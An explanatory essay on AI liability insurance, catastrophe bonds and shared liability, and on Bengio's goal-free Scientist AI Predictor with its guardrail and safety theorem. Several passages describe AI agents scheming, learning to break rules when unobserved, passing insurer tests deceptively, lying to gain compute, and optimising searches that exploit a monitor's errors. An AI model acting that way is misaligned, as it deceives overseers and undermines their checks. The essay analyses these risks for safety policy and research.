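A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets runs agents that have a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. Better containment would cost $40 million a year and cut the chance to 0.4 percent. It would prevent an average of $60 million of harm a year (0.6 percent of $10 billion), so it is worth the money to society. But the developer can't lose more than its $2 billion, so containment saves it an average of only $12 million a year (0.6 percent of $2 billion). Even under strict liability, the developer is better off financially without the containment.

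Insurance for the whole $10 billion can correct this. The table ignores the insurer's expenses and profit.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost without containment | Yearly cost with containment | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $20 million in expected losses | $8 million in expected losses + $40 million | Leave it out |
| Full insurance, priced to risk | $100 million premium | $40 million premium + $40 million | Install it |
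| Full insurance, flat premium | $100 million premium | $100 million premium + $40 million | Leave it out |

If the premium reflects risk, containment lowers the developer's bill by $60 million, the same amount it saves society. If the premium is flat, the developer gains nothing by being careful. It even loses its original $12 million incentive, because the insurer now pays for everything. Economists call this effect moral hazard.

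The developer would not buy full insurance voluntarily, because going without costs it $20 million a year on average, while full cover costs at least $80 million. Bengio's program therefore needs a legal duty to insure, but that duty could require less than full cover. If the developer had to insure the first $5 billion and still risked its own assets above that, containment would save it 0.6 percent of the combined $7 billion, or $42 million, which is just enough to make containment worthwhile.

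The largest companies could pay large judgments. Alphabet, Google's parent, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024 and could pay one of $10 billion. But no developer or insurer could pay for a disaster on the scale of the COVID pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

### The nuclear precedent

The best-known model for "nuclear-style" insurance is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to get a commercial nuclear industry started. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners must accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, give up most of their legal defenses. Victims then don't have to work out whether the owner, the designer or the maker of a valve was at fault.

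The figures below come mainly from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, which dates from July 2025.

| Part of the damage | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $500 million | Private insurers, under a policy that each site's owner must buy | $500 million per site |
| The next $15 billion | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, after the accident | About $158 million per reactor |
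| A 5 percent surcharge | The same owners | About $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed sum or source |

The average site paid about $1.5 million for its private policy in 2025. The law limits the owners' shared payments to $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years.

The largest payout so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has yet used up the private policy, so the shared payments and the cap remain untested. The Fukushima disaster in 2011, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident at one American site would be capped at $47.8 billion,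 according to the Congressional Research Service. Critics call the cap a subsidy for nuclear power, since someone else would bear the rest. Supporters reply that victims get a reliable source of money, which an ordinary lawsuit might not give them.

The price of the private policy depends partly on risk. The pool that sells it, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers who inspect and rate plants. After an accident, every owner owes the same shared payment, however careful it was, so each has a reason to watch the others. The industry's inspection body once had a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by showing the utility's board and the regulator warnings that the two executives had ignored. But American reactors also operate under licenses and constant federal inspection, so it is hard to tell how much of their good safety record comes from insurance.

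### Trout's version for AI

Cristian Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adapted the nuclear system to AI. His plan covers "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of failure, or the target, such as a power grid. Frontier developers would face strict liability for these events and would have to insure against it. Their liability would be capped, and no one else would be liable.

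Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what a victim can collect, so the cap favors AI companies less than it seems to. A $10 billion cap with compulsory insurance would make five times as much money available for claims against the developer in the example as there is now. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make anyone more careful. He expects it would only lead companies to do less, which someone who shares Bengio's fears might welcome.

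Trout also thinks a premium would correct for overconfidence. The developers that get furthest ahead are probably the ones that most underestimate the danger, a form of what economists call the winner's curse. Paying a premium every year would make such a company account for a remote disaster it could otherwise ignore.

Exclusive liability makes only one company liable for a disaster, so that insurers can commit more to each policy. If the developer, the customer and the cloud provider could all be sued, each would need its own policy, and insurers would have to set money aside for all of them. The disadvantage is that a hospital group could ignore the developer's advice, give an agent control of every patient's records, and owe nothing for the resulting catastrophe. The rule makes most sense if Bengio is right that the dangerous tendencies come from training, because otherwise it would exempt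 from liability the customers who cause more of the harm.

A cap would also meet political resistance. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to make the government a liability shield for AI companies. "We cannot absolve you of responsibility," he told them. But if the government doesn't cover losses above a cap, the victims will have to bear them.

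Other proposals would give the government a fixed share of the risk. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, combines compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for smaller, recurring losses and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for the rarest disasters. The American government already shares the cost of large terrorist attacks with insurers, up to $100 billion a year. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a similar backstop, with examples from health care and self-driving cars.

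### Can insurers tell a careful developer from a careless one?

Insurance makes a developer more careful only if the insurer can tell how careful the developer is and charges less for greater care. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will do this for AI, because insurers largely failed to do it for cyberattacks.

Companies rarely had to report cyberattacks, so insurers didn't know how often attacks happened or what they cost. A surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. They judged customers mainly by questionnaires that missed the technical details, and set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so premiums varied little with how careful a company was. An insurer that asked harder questions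 risked losing customers to one that didn't. Insurers also had little evidence about which precautions worked, partly because the lawyers they hired after an attack sometimes kept such facts out of the record for fear they would be used in court.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI agents, whose failures are often invisible to outsiders. They think insurers would do more to help developers avoid liability than to help them avoid harm. They would rather start with mandatory reporting, which would give insurers and governments the data they lack. Bengio's demand that developers report every security incident would therefore make the compulsory insurance he wants work better.

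Replying to the skeptics in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) agrees that insurance won't work well without help from governments, but thinks they make too much of missing data. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that hopes to profit from this market. He argues that every new risk lacks a history, and that AI is easier to study than early reactors were because insurers can cheaply test a live system by trying to make it fail. In the 1970s, with very few accidents to go on, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. That turned out to be roughly right, while the estimate in a government report of the time was one per 20,000 years.

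Cyber insurers have also improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on some precautions that every customer must take, such as a second proof of identity at login.

Trout adds that even crude pricing would slow a reckless industry, because premiums would still rise with the scale of a company's activity. This is true, but crude pricing can also stop activity that is worth continuing. Suppose the developer in the example earns $70 million a year from its agents. Without insurance, it sells them, since its own expected loss is only $20 million. A flat premium of $100 million would rightly stop it, because the agents cost society $80 million a year even with containment. If the agents earn $90 million, they are worth selling with containment. Insurance priced to risk would lead the developer to install containment and keep selling, while the flat premium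 would drive it out of the market.

### Rare disasters and shared faults

Trout and Weil both favor compulsory insurance but disagree about the largest risks. Trout thinks insurers handle rare catastrophes best, because the prospect of a ruinous claim makes them inspect customers and model what could go wrong. Trout's review of the evidence, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), found some support for this in studies of pollution. Insurance against small, frequent spills sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against disasters such as leaks from storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

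Weil thinks insurers will price reasonably likely harms well and neglect the extreme ones. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has no more reason than the developer to worry about how large the damage might be. He proposes making insurers disclose their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones, and keeping public oversight of the largest dangers. He also argues that containment and monitoring, which reduce ordinary claims, would make catastrophes less likely.

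The two views apply to disasters of different sizes. A group of insurers could survive a $10 billion claim and would have good reason to prevent one, but a $16 trillion claim would bankrupt any insurer.

Insurers also have to think of a disaster before they can price it. Trout found that they did fairly well with nuclear accidents, which they knew they were covering, but badly with terrorism before September 11, 2001, and with COVID business closures. After losing $32.5 billion in the 2001 attacks, insurers quickly limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and construction projects stalled because banks wouldn't lend without it. The US government now makes insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. Carpenter's *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026) recommends the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

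Losses that happen together are a separate problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million because of its AI agent. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year, and a reserve of $20 million is enough in nearly every year. Now suppose all the agents run on one model, and a single fault would make them all fail at once. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $1 billion. It needs a reserve 50 times larger, so it will either charge higher premiums or refuse to sell the cover. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy as much cover as they want, even for harms far smaller than the catastrophes experts warn about.

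### Insuring against an agent that adapts

Insurers can handle fire more easily than burglary because fire doesn't adapt to precautions. Cyber insurance was difficult partly because attackers kept changing their methods. Trout expects less of this from AI, "at least where AI systems aren't scheming against their creators," but scheming is what worries Bengio most.

If Bengio is right, reinforcement learning can teach an agent to break rules when it is unlikely to be caught. The tests Trout recommends would then mislead insurers, who might give an agent that had learned to pass them the same discount as a safe one. Losses would also be linked, because copies of one model may all break rules together, as hundreds did in the Hugging Face attack. Insuring 10,000 copies of such an agent would therefore be closer to insuring one large risk than 10,000 small ones.

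Standard American liability policies exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. A developer doesn't intend its agents to attack anyone, but if it had already seen earlier agents do so, the insurer could argue that the developer expected the next attack and refuse to pay. A law that makes insurance compulsory would have to bar insurers from refusing on this ground, or victims would lose their cover in the cases where the developer had the most warning.

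The case for compulsory insurance doesn't depend on AI systems having goals of their own. An obedient agent can cause more harm when misused than its developer could pay for, and a chemical plant can do the same to its owner. Insurance would work better if AI systems never acquired their own goals, because ordinary mistakes tend to recur and aren't deliberately hidden from inspectors.

### Catastrophe bonds

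Investors could supply money that insurers won't. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Weil and his co-author Reti borrow a method that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer sets up a separate company that sells bonds and keeps the investors' money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a high yearly return. If a defined AI disaster happens, the money goes toward the damages and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

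The bond's money is raised before any disaster, so the payout doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent, but the bond is expensive. Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year. Because the risk is new and hard to estimate, investors would want a further four to six times that, making the yearly payment 10 to 14 percent of the money raised. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, they could together raise $350 million to $500 million. By comparison, a nuclear site gets $500 million of private cover for about $1.5 million a year.

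Such high prices could make developers more careful if the prices fell when developers improved their safety. Reti and Weil would tie each developer's payment to an independent index of its safety practices. Suppose the developer with $2 billion in assets raises $500 million through a bond and pays six times the expected loss. Containment cuts the expected loss from 1 to 0.4 percent, so the yearly payment falls from $30 million to $12 million. The developer also saves $12 million on its own assets, for a total gain of $30 million, but containment costs $40 million. With a bond of $800 million, it would gain slightly more than $40 million and would install the containment.

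The index would need the reliable safety assessments that Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers lack. The contract would also need to define a disaster clearly. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. The contract could instead pay after a measurable event, such as an agent gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, but such an event might do little harm, and a real disaster might not trigger payment. It could also pay based on the whole industry's losses, which would avoid arguments about whose agent was to blame but give each developer less reason to be careful.

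AI stocks would probably fall after a disaster, so bond investors who also owned them would lose on both. Reti and Weil suggest that these investors could offset the loss by betting against technology stocks. They also think a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that investors see more danger than the developers do.

### Making the other developers pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one can't. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, judged by measures such as computing power and revenue from AI. The shared payments under Price-Anderson are similar, except that reactor owners all pay the same.

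In the example, the responsible developer pays its $2 billion, and four others split the remaining $8 billion. Containment at the responsible developer would save each of the four 0.6 percent of $2 billion, or $12 million a year. Together they would save $48 million, so they would gain even if they paid the whole $40 million for containment. The responsible developer would still save only $12 million, so the scheme depends on whether the others can see the problem and act on it.

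Nuclear utilities could do this because they mostly don't compete for the same customers. AI companies keep their methods secret from each other, and agreements between them could break antitrust law, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption. That would give established companies a say in how a new rival works, which could worsen the concentration of power that Bengio fears. There are also far fewer AI companies to share the bill. If the six that signed the White House accord had to provide the same $15 billion as the owners of 95 reactors, each would owe $2.5 billion, perhaps just after a disaster had reduced the company's value.

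Friedman would normally make the responsible company spend everything it has before the other companies pay, to limit moral hazard. But he would consider exceptions, for example if the responsible company were close to an important safety discovery or if a less scrupulous company might buy its technology.

No pooling of money can cover the most extreme harms. Weil's remedy, proposed in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* and elsewhere, is to award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that came close to catastrophe. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, an average of $100 million a year, and a near miss once every 20 years. A $2 billion penalty for each near miss would also cost $100 million a year on average, and the developer could afford to pay it. Courts would have to judge how close each accident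 had come to catastrophe, which is nearly as hard as pricing the catastrophe itself.

### Developers who couldn't buy cover

Large companies could meet an insurance duty by insuring themselves. Google and Microsoft already use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent. A captive with $10 billion in real reserves would give its parent a strong reason to be careful, but nobody independent would inspect the parent's work. If the reserves were small, the parent wouldn't have even that reason to be careful. Trout would therefore not let companies meet the duty through captives that insure only their parent.

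Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) suggest that AI companies form one to enforce safety standards, review each other's incidents and pay for shared research. If the companies refused, Trout would let the government require them to buy insurance and make insurers sell it jointly.

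Small companies with ordinary products can already find some insurance. Trout, Dattani and Kvist report in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that smaller AI vendors buy it to win contracts from businesses that don't yet trust them. But some insurers are now excluding AI from their policies. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that this may also hold back the businesses that use AI.

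Open-weight developers would have the most trouble with compulsory insurance. An insurer can cover a closed model one year at a time, but nobody can recall an open model if the insurer refuses to renew. Weil proposes that insurers reassess any developer that moves from closed to open release, and the new price could be very high. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster for which its developer would be liable. The average loss is $1 million a year, but at the prices Reti and Weil expect for bonds, cover would cost $5 million to $7 million a year for as long as anyone used the model. A university laboratory could not pay that, and a company that gave the model away would have little reason to.

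Exempting small developers, the obvious remedy, would leave out those with the least reason to be careful. If a start-up with $20 million in assets faced the risk in the example, containment would save it only $120,000 a year. Nuclear law partly exempts small reactors. Those below 100 megawatts need at most $74 million of private cover, and the government pays for further damage up to a total of $560 million. That is reasonable because a small reactor contains less radioactive material, but a small AI company may release a model as dangerous as a large company's.

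An exemption for contained research makes more sense, as it does for liability. But a laboratory would still need insurance before publishing a powerful model, so the exemption wouldn't protect open-weight releases.

Governments could instead require whoever runs an open model to carry insurance, as car owners must. A hospital group running its own copy as an agent would buy a policy, and the insurer could check which records the agent could change. Universities could go on publishing models. People who meant to do harm, or to disappear afterward, would be the least likely to buy insurance. Cloud companies could ask for proof of insurance before renting out their computers, but nobody would check a person running a model at home.

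A fund paid for by a levy on AI companies could compensate the victims of uninsured agents. The United States has such a fund for oil spills, paid for largely by a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout thinks that these funds do less to prevent harm than any other kind of insurance, because careful and careless companies pay the same, and that they make sense only alongside strict regulation. An AI fund could pay the trucking company its missing $300,000, but it would give the person who started the agent no reason to be more careful.

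## Can a capable AI be built that pursues no goals of its own?

Bengio's rules for AI agents would cost much less if people could get most of what they want from AI without agents. In the earlier example, a one-year delay that cost $200 billion was worthwhile only if it cut the probability of disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points. If an AI without goals could supply 60 percent of the benefits lost during that year, the delay would cost $80 billion and would be worthwhile if it cut the probability by more than 0.16 points.

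Bengio made a political version of this argument in an interview published in May 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. He said that governments caught in the race would find regulation much easier if a demonstrably safe way to build competent AI existed. He would still want rules, because some companies would ignore the safe method.

Bengio's candidate is Scientist AI, which is meant to avoid the goals that nobody chose and that he blames on current training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed using it to help scientists, check what AI agents are about to do, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. A non-technical overview on LawZero's *Research* page treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the power to act on the world. LawZero wants to limit the last two while making the system as intelligent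 as possible. Bengio usually compares it to a climate model, which can forecast a flood without wanting it to happen. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he likened today's training to teaching an actor to imitate or please people, and his own approach to training a psychologist, who tries to explain why people say what they say.

### Claims, facts and probabilities

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the design. Its central component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Ordinary code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, sends it questions and selects which answers to release. Developers could keep the network designs and much of the data they use for chatbots, but they would change how the data is presented and the training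 objective.

Before training, software would rewrite the data so that every record is either a claim or a fact. If a seller's website states that a herbal pill prevents colds, the record becomes "the seller's website stated in March that the pill prevents colds", which is true even if the pill is useless. Nearly all text would be recorded as claims, with its source and date. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would be recorded as facts.

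Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the facts matter mainly because they teach the network what a factual statement looks like. People can then ask "does the pill prevent colds?" in that form and get an estimate of the truth, whereas an ordinary language model gives the kind of answer a person would give. To extend factual statements to subjects such as psychology, where hardly anything is proven, the design also requires the system to consider, whenever a source makes a claim, that the source may have made it because it is true.

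Training then pushes the Predictor toward the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that someone should hold after starting from a neutral view and taking account of all the evidence. Suppose the neutral view gives the pill a 10 percent chance of working, and a thousand websites recommend it. The chance of seeing so many recommendations is 90 percent if the pill works and still 60 percent if it doesn't, because the websites copy each other's advertisements. The probability that it works therefore rises only to about 14 percent. Then a clinical trial finds no benefit, a result with a 5 percent chance if the pill works and an 80 percent chance if it doesn't. The probability falls to about 1 percent, however many more websites repeat the advertisement.

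Current chatbots don't simply repeat the claims that appear most often in their training data. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, pointed out that they mostly reject conspiracy theories, and Bengio agreed. Bengio is more concerned about false beliefs that most people share, which he says current models do learn.

For hard questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, like the steps of an argument. The Predictor gives each one a probability, and the system combines them into an answer. People can read the steps, and training penalizes steps that contradict each other. But no computer can work out the exact posterior over every statement in a language, so the Predictor only approximates it. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power.

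### Training that ignores consequences

An accurate forecaster can still be dangerous if its training rewards it for being right about the future. For example, a system might announce a 90 percent chance that a bank will fail, causing depositors to withdraw their money and the bank to fail. The system would then score well, and training on that score would favor alarming, self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio described a worse case to 80,000 Hours, in which a system with the goal of being right forever lies to people to get more computing power, or gets rid of people to make the world easier to predict.

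The Scientist AI design trains its Predictor on a fixed set of past records and never uses the effects of released predictions as a reward. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. Developers may train the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, but they may not prefer one version to another because of those effects. For example, if a bank fails after the Predictor forecasts its failure, that event can enter the data for a later version as one more event to explain.

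Under this rule, a company could not even release two versions and keep whichever one customers liked better, which is an obvious way to improve a product. But the rule gives independent experts something fairly concrete to check before training. They could read the training code and look for any signal that depends on consequences, which should be easier than working out what goals a finished agent has.

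Bengio and colleagues also state the condition mathematically. If two futures were equally likely beforehand, swapping their labels must leave training unchanged, so training can't favor a Predictor for bringing one of them about. In their example, a marker drifts along a line and the forecasts influence its moves. A Predictor that meets the condition can't steer the marker toward +10 from everywhere on the line, because it would have to pull equally hard toward −10. It could still hold the marker at zero, which is its own mirror image, so the condition doesn't prevent all steering. Bengio and colleagues admit that outsiders would find the condition hard to verify from a system's behavior.

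Some questions have more than one accurate answer. If the system predicts that a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing, depositors may stay calm and the chance may really be 5 percent. A prediction of 90 percent could be just as accurate if it led them to withdraw their money. The scaffold, not the Predictor, chooses between these answers using written criteria that people can inspect, such as preferring the answer that leads to less harm.

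### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if the system answers and if it stays silent. It compares the two in log-odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. The scaffold withholds the answer if

ln[*p*<sub>1</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)] − ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)] ≥ α,

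where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability of harm if the system answers, *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability if it abstains, and α is a threshold that people choose.

If someone asks how to mix two pesticides, the harm might be a poisoning. Its probability might be 0.1 percent if the system abstains and 0.4 percent if it answers, which are log-odds of about −6.91 and −5.52. Answering raises the log-odds by 1.39, which is above the threshold of 1, so the system abstains. The other rows below use the same threshold.

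| Harm if it abstains | Harm if it answers | Rise in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.39 | Withheld |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Released |
| 0.0001% | 0.0004% | 1.39 | Withheld |
| 20% | 35% | 0.77 | Released |

For rare harms, a threshold of 1 stops any answer that would multiply the risk by more than about 2.7. This suits catastrophes, which are normally very unlikely. It works badly for common harms. The last answer in the table, for example, adds 15 percentage points to the risk and is still allowed. A designer would need a lower threshold for common harms, and Bengio thinks society should decide how much risk to accept for each kind of harm.

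The rule also assumes that declining to answer is safe. If a nurse asks for the antidote to a poison and the system abstains, the patient may die, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis. Small risks can also add up. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.9 would all pass the test, but if their effects accumulated, they would raise the probability of harm from 0.1 percent to about 89 percent. The researchers suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but leave the details to later work.

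The same check could apply to an existing AI agent. Before the hospital's agent marked a referral as incomplete, the scaffold would estimate how likely a patient was to miss an operation as a result. Bengio argued in his 2025 talk that forecasting harm doesn't require goals. He compared the monitor to a prison guard, who must be honest even if the prisoner is not.

### What the safety theorem proves

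Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, with the guardrail on, its answers would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. They prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Before training, a network's parameters are random. If such networks are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal probabilities, *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If *C* could be a billion, the theorem would offer no protection.

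They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many wrong safety judgments that all favor the same harmful plan. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 harmful turns with each of 100 users. If 1 percent of Predictors would make each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

They stress that this number is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. One false belief, for example that cutting off one's family is good for depression, could cause all 10,000 errors, and the share could then be nearer 1 percent. The researchers reply that such a consistent error would clash with other evidence, and that training would penalize the clash. That is plausible, but they haven't shown it for any particular harm.

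*C* should be small because training contains no signal that rewards harmful consequences, so it could favor dangerous Predictors only by accident. By the researchers' own account, the proof is simple algebra once readers accept this. Nearly everything therefore depends on the assumptions:

- Training never rewards or selects a Predictor for the consequences of its answers.
- Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of accuracy.
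- Training does not greatly increase their share.
- The starting view is neutral, and nobody has picked the data to produce a harmful result.
- A Predictor with the ideal probabilities would itself be safe behind the guardrail, over the whole period of use.

Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* in practice. Testers could show that a claimed value was too low by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove it right. Researchers also can't generate a thousand capable networks and count the dangerous ones, because a network with random parameters almost never performs as well as a trained one. Readers who doubt the assumption about *C* can rely on a weaker argument that enough computing power brings the Predictor close to the ideal probabilities. That argument doesn't establish how much is enough.

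The theorem concerns only hidden goals in the Predictor. It doesn't cover misuse, such as a terrorist removing the guardrail and asking for help, or unintentional errors. If the data contain no sign that a new chemical is toxic, even the ideal probabilities won't reflect the danger. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors.

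LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), reports most of these limits and calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions. It also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This claim can hold only for the danger the theorem addresses, because a more accurate Predictor would also be more useful to a terrorist.

### What LawZero has tested

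The July paper contains no experiments. It specifies what the rewriting of claims and facts must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it. The one experimental study on LawZero's *Research* page tests ordinary language models. Damiano Fornasiere, Bengio and others disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while they processed one sentence in a text, then asked them which sentence it was. The models answered easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these types of disturbance in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might be able to tell that it is in training. The study provides evidence about the problem that Scientist AI is meant to solve, but not about whether Scientist AI would solve it.

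Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also take a larger existing model, continue its training with the new method, and see whether it became less deceptive as training went on.

To persuade companies, LawZero also has to show that its method doesn't make models less capable. But Bengio said that most open-weight models score lower on standard tests after a little further training on anything. He suspects that their developers had trained them too closely to the tests. A lower score after Scientist AI training would therefore be hard to interpret.

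Goldman (2026) reported in January that Bengio's recent research had shifted his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". Bengio later explained that this optimism came mostly from mathematical work. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as something researchers were building.

### Does the outside code bring the goals back?

Anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, then takes that action. Bengio accepts this and now includes it in his plan. He told 80,000 Hours that he could have explained the idea better, because he had talked so much about predictors without goals that people overlooked the agents he hoped to build from them.

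In such an agent, people would write the goal into code that others could read, and the guardrail would check each action. This would deal with goals that nobody chose, but a badly chosen goal would still be a problem. The hospital group openly told its agent to shorten the average wait, and the harm came from how the agent did it. Someone reading the code would see the instruction to shorten the wait, and perhaps a line that picks the highest-scoring plan, but not what that plan would be.

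A thorough search can also find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the code considers 10,000 plans for the waiting list, 2,000 of which would harm patients, and the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000. On average, two harmful plans get through. If those plans shorten the list more than the honest ones do, the code will pick one of them. With only ten plans, two of them harmful, the chance of a harmful plan getting through would be about 0.2 percent. The risk of choosing a harmful plan grows with the number of plans considered, even though no part of the system has learned to cheat.

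Bengio proposes using one network for both planning and checking, and training it so that planning never exploits questions on which the guardrail is unsure. The system would also estimate how far to trust each answer and reject actions when it was too uncertain. This should catch many mistakes, but not the guardrail's confident ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that confident errors become rare with enough training, but only across the questions that people typically ask, and a search for the best plan may lead to unusual ones.

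He believes the mathematics behind the Predictor can be extended to agents, but the July paper doesn't cover agents. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one safeguard among several. For example, if the scaffold proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the consequences, and independent checks would add to its assessment. Those checks would protect against a flaw in the Predictor if they didn't share it.

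### Would people choose it over an agent?

A hospital might want an AI to reschedule appointments, but Scientist AI estimates probabilities rather than taking actions. Wiblin calls this the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI until recently. Bengio proposes starting with a guardrail that companies could add to the agents they already sell. Wiblin estimated that a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing required. Bengio broadly agreed, but said a guardrail might need less because it specializes in predicting harm. He added that using a second full-scale agent as the monitor also doubles the computing required, and that nobody can be sure such a monitor is honest.

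The guardrail would also slow agents down whenever it was unsure. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the guardrail can't judge 5 percent of them, someone has to review 50. A clerk could manage that, but a company running 10,000 such agents would have 500,000 actions to review each day.

A system without goals would be at the smallest disadvantage in science. It could estimate which experiment would best distinguish between two theories, and a person could carry out the experiment. Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models, because a system that learns the causes behind its data should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it were true. Bengio replied that the companies did not yet understand the method, partly because he had not published the mathematics, and that competition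 kept them focused on small improvements to their existing methods. The first explanation has been weaker since the mathematics came out in July.

Practical skill is another difficulty. A few years ago, models that knew a great deal could barely use a web page, and developers had to train them specially to act. Bengio thinks a Scientist AI could learn practical skills from records of what people and agents did and what happened next, without being rewarded for its own successes. But many of the most useful records would come from agents, so the safer system might depend on other developers continuing to run dangerous agents.

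Regulation could make predictors more competitive with agents, for example if a license for a powerful agent took months and required expensive insurance, while predictors faced neither requirement. But legislators may wait for a working alternative before they restrict agents, and companies may not pay for one until those restrictions exist. LawZero is trying to start developing one through small experiments, without waiting for legislators or companies to act.

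### If AI systems never acquire goals

The case for Scientist AI depends more than the case for licensing or insurance does on Bengio's view that AI systems may come to pursue goals nobody gave them. If they never did, developers would have little reason to rebuild training around avoiding such goals. A check on harmful actions would still help against mistakes and misuse, but an ordinary model could do the checking, because it would have no hidden goal that led it to let bad actions through. A model that gave calibrated probabilities would still be a better product than one that flattered its users, but that is hardly a reason for public policy.

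Even if Scientist AI worked, the rest of the program would still be needed. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was now probably a more likely catastrophe than loss of control, because he sees a way to avoid at least unintended loss of control. He therefore wants countries to agree to use safe methods, not to use AI to dominate each other, and to share the benefits.

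### Can it arrive in time?

According to Wiblin, critics of the project argue that Scientist AI may come too late to matter because frontier AI is advancing so fast and costs so much to match. Bengio wants a plan that can deliver something useful whenever it is needed, with stronger guarantees if there is more time. Early versions would be rough guardrails that don't meet all the theorem's conditions, but he hopes they would reduce the risk enough to gain time for better ones.

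Bengio conceded that a rough guardrail could fail against a much more capable agent. The quickest way to build a stronger one is to continue training an existing model, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to models trained from scratch. An existing model would also have learned by imitating human writing, which Bengio regards as one source of hidden goals, though he thinks the result would probably be fine. The version most likely to be ready in time would therefore lack the guarantee, and people would have to judge it by tests, like any other model.

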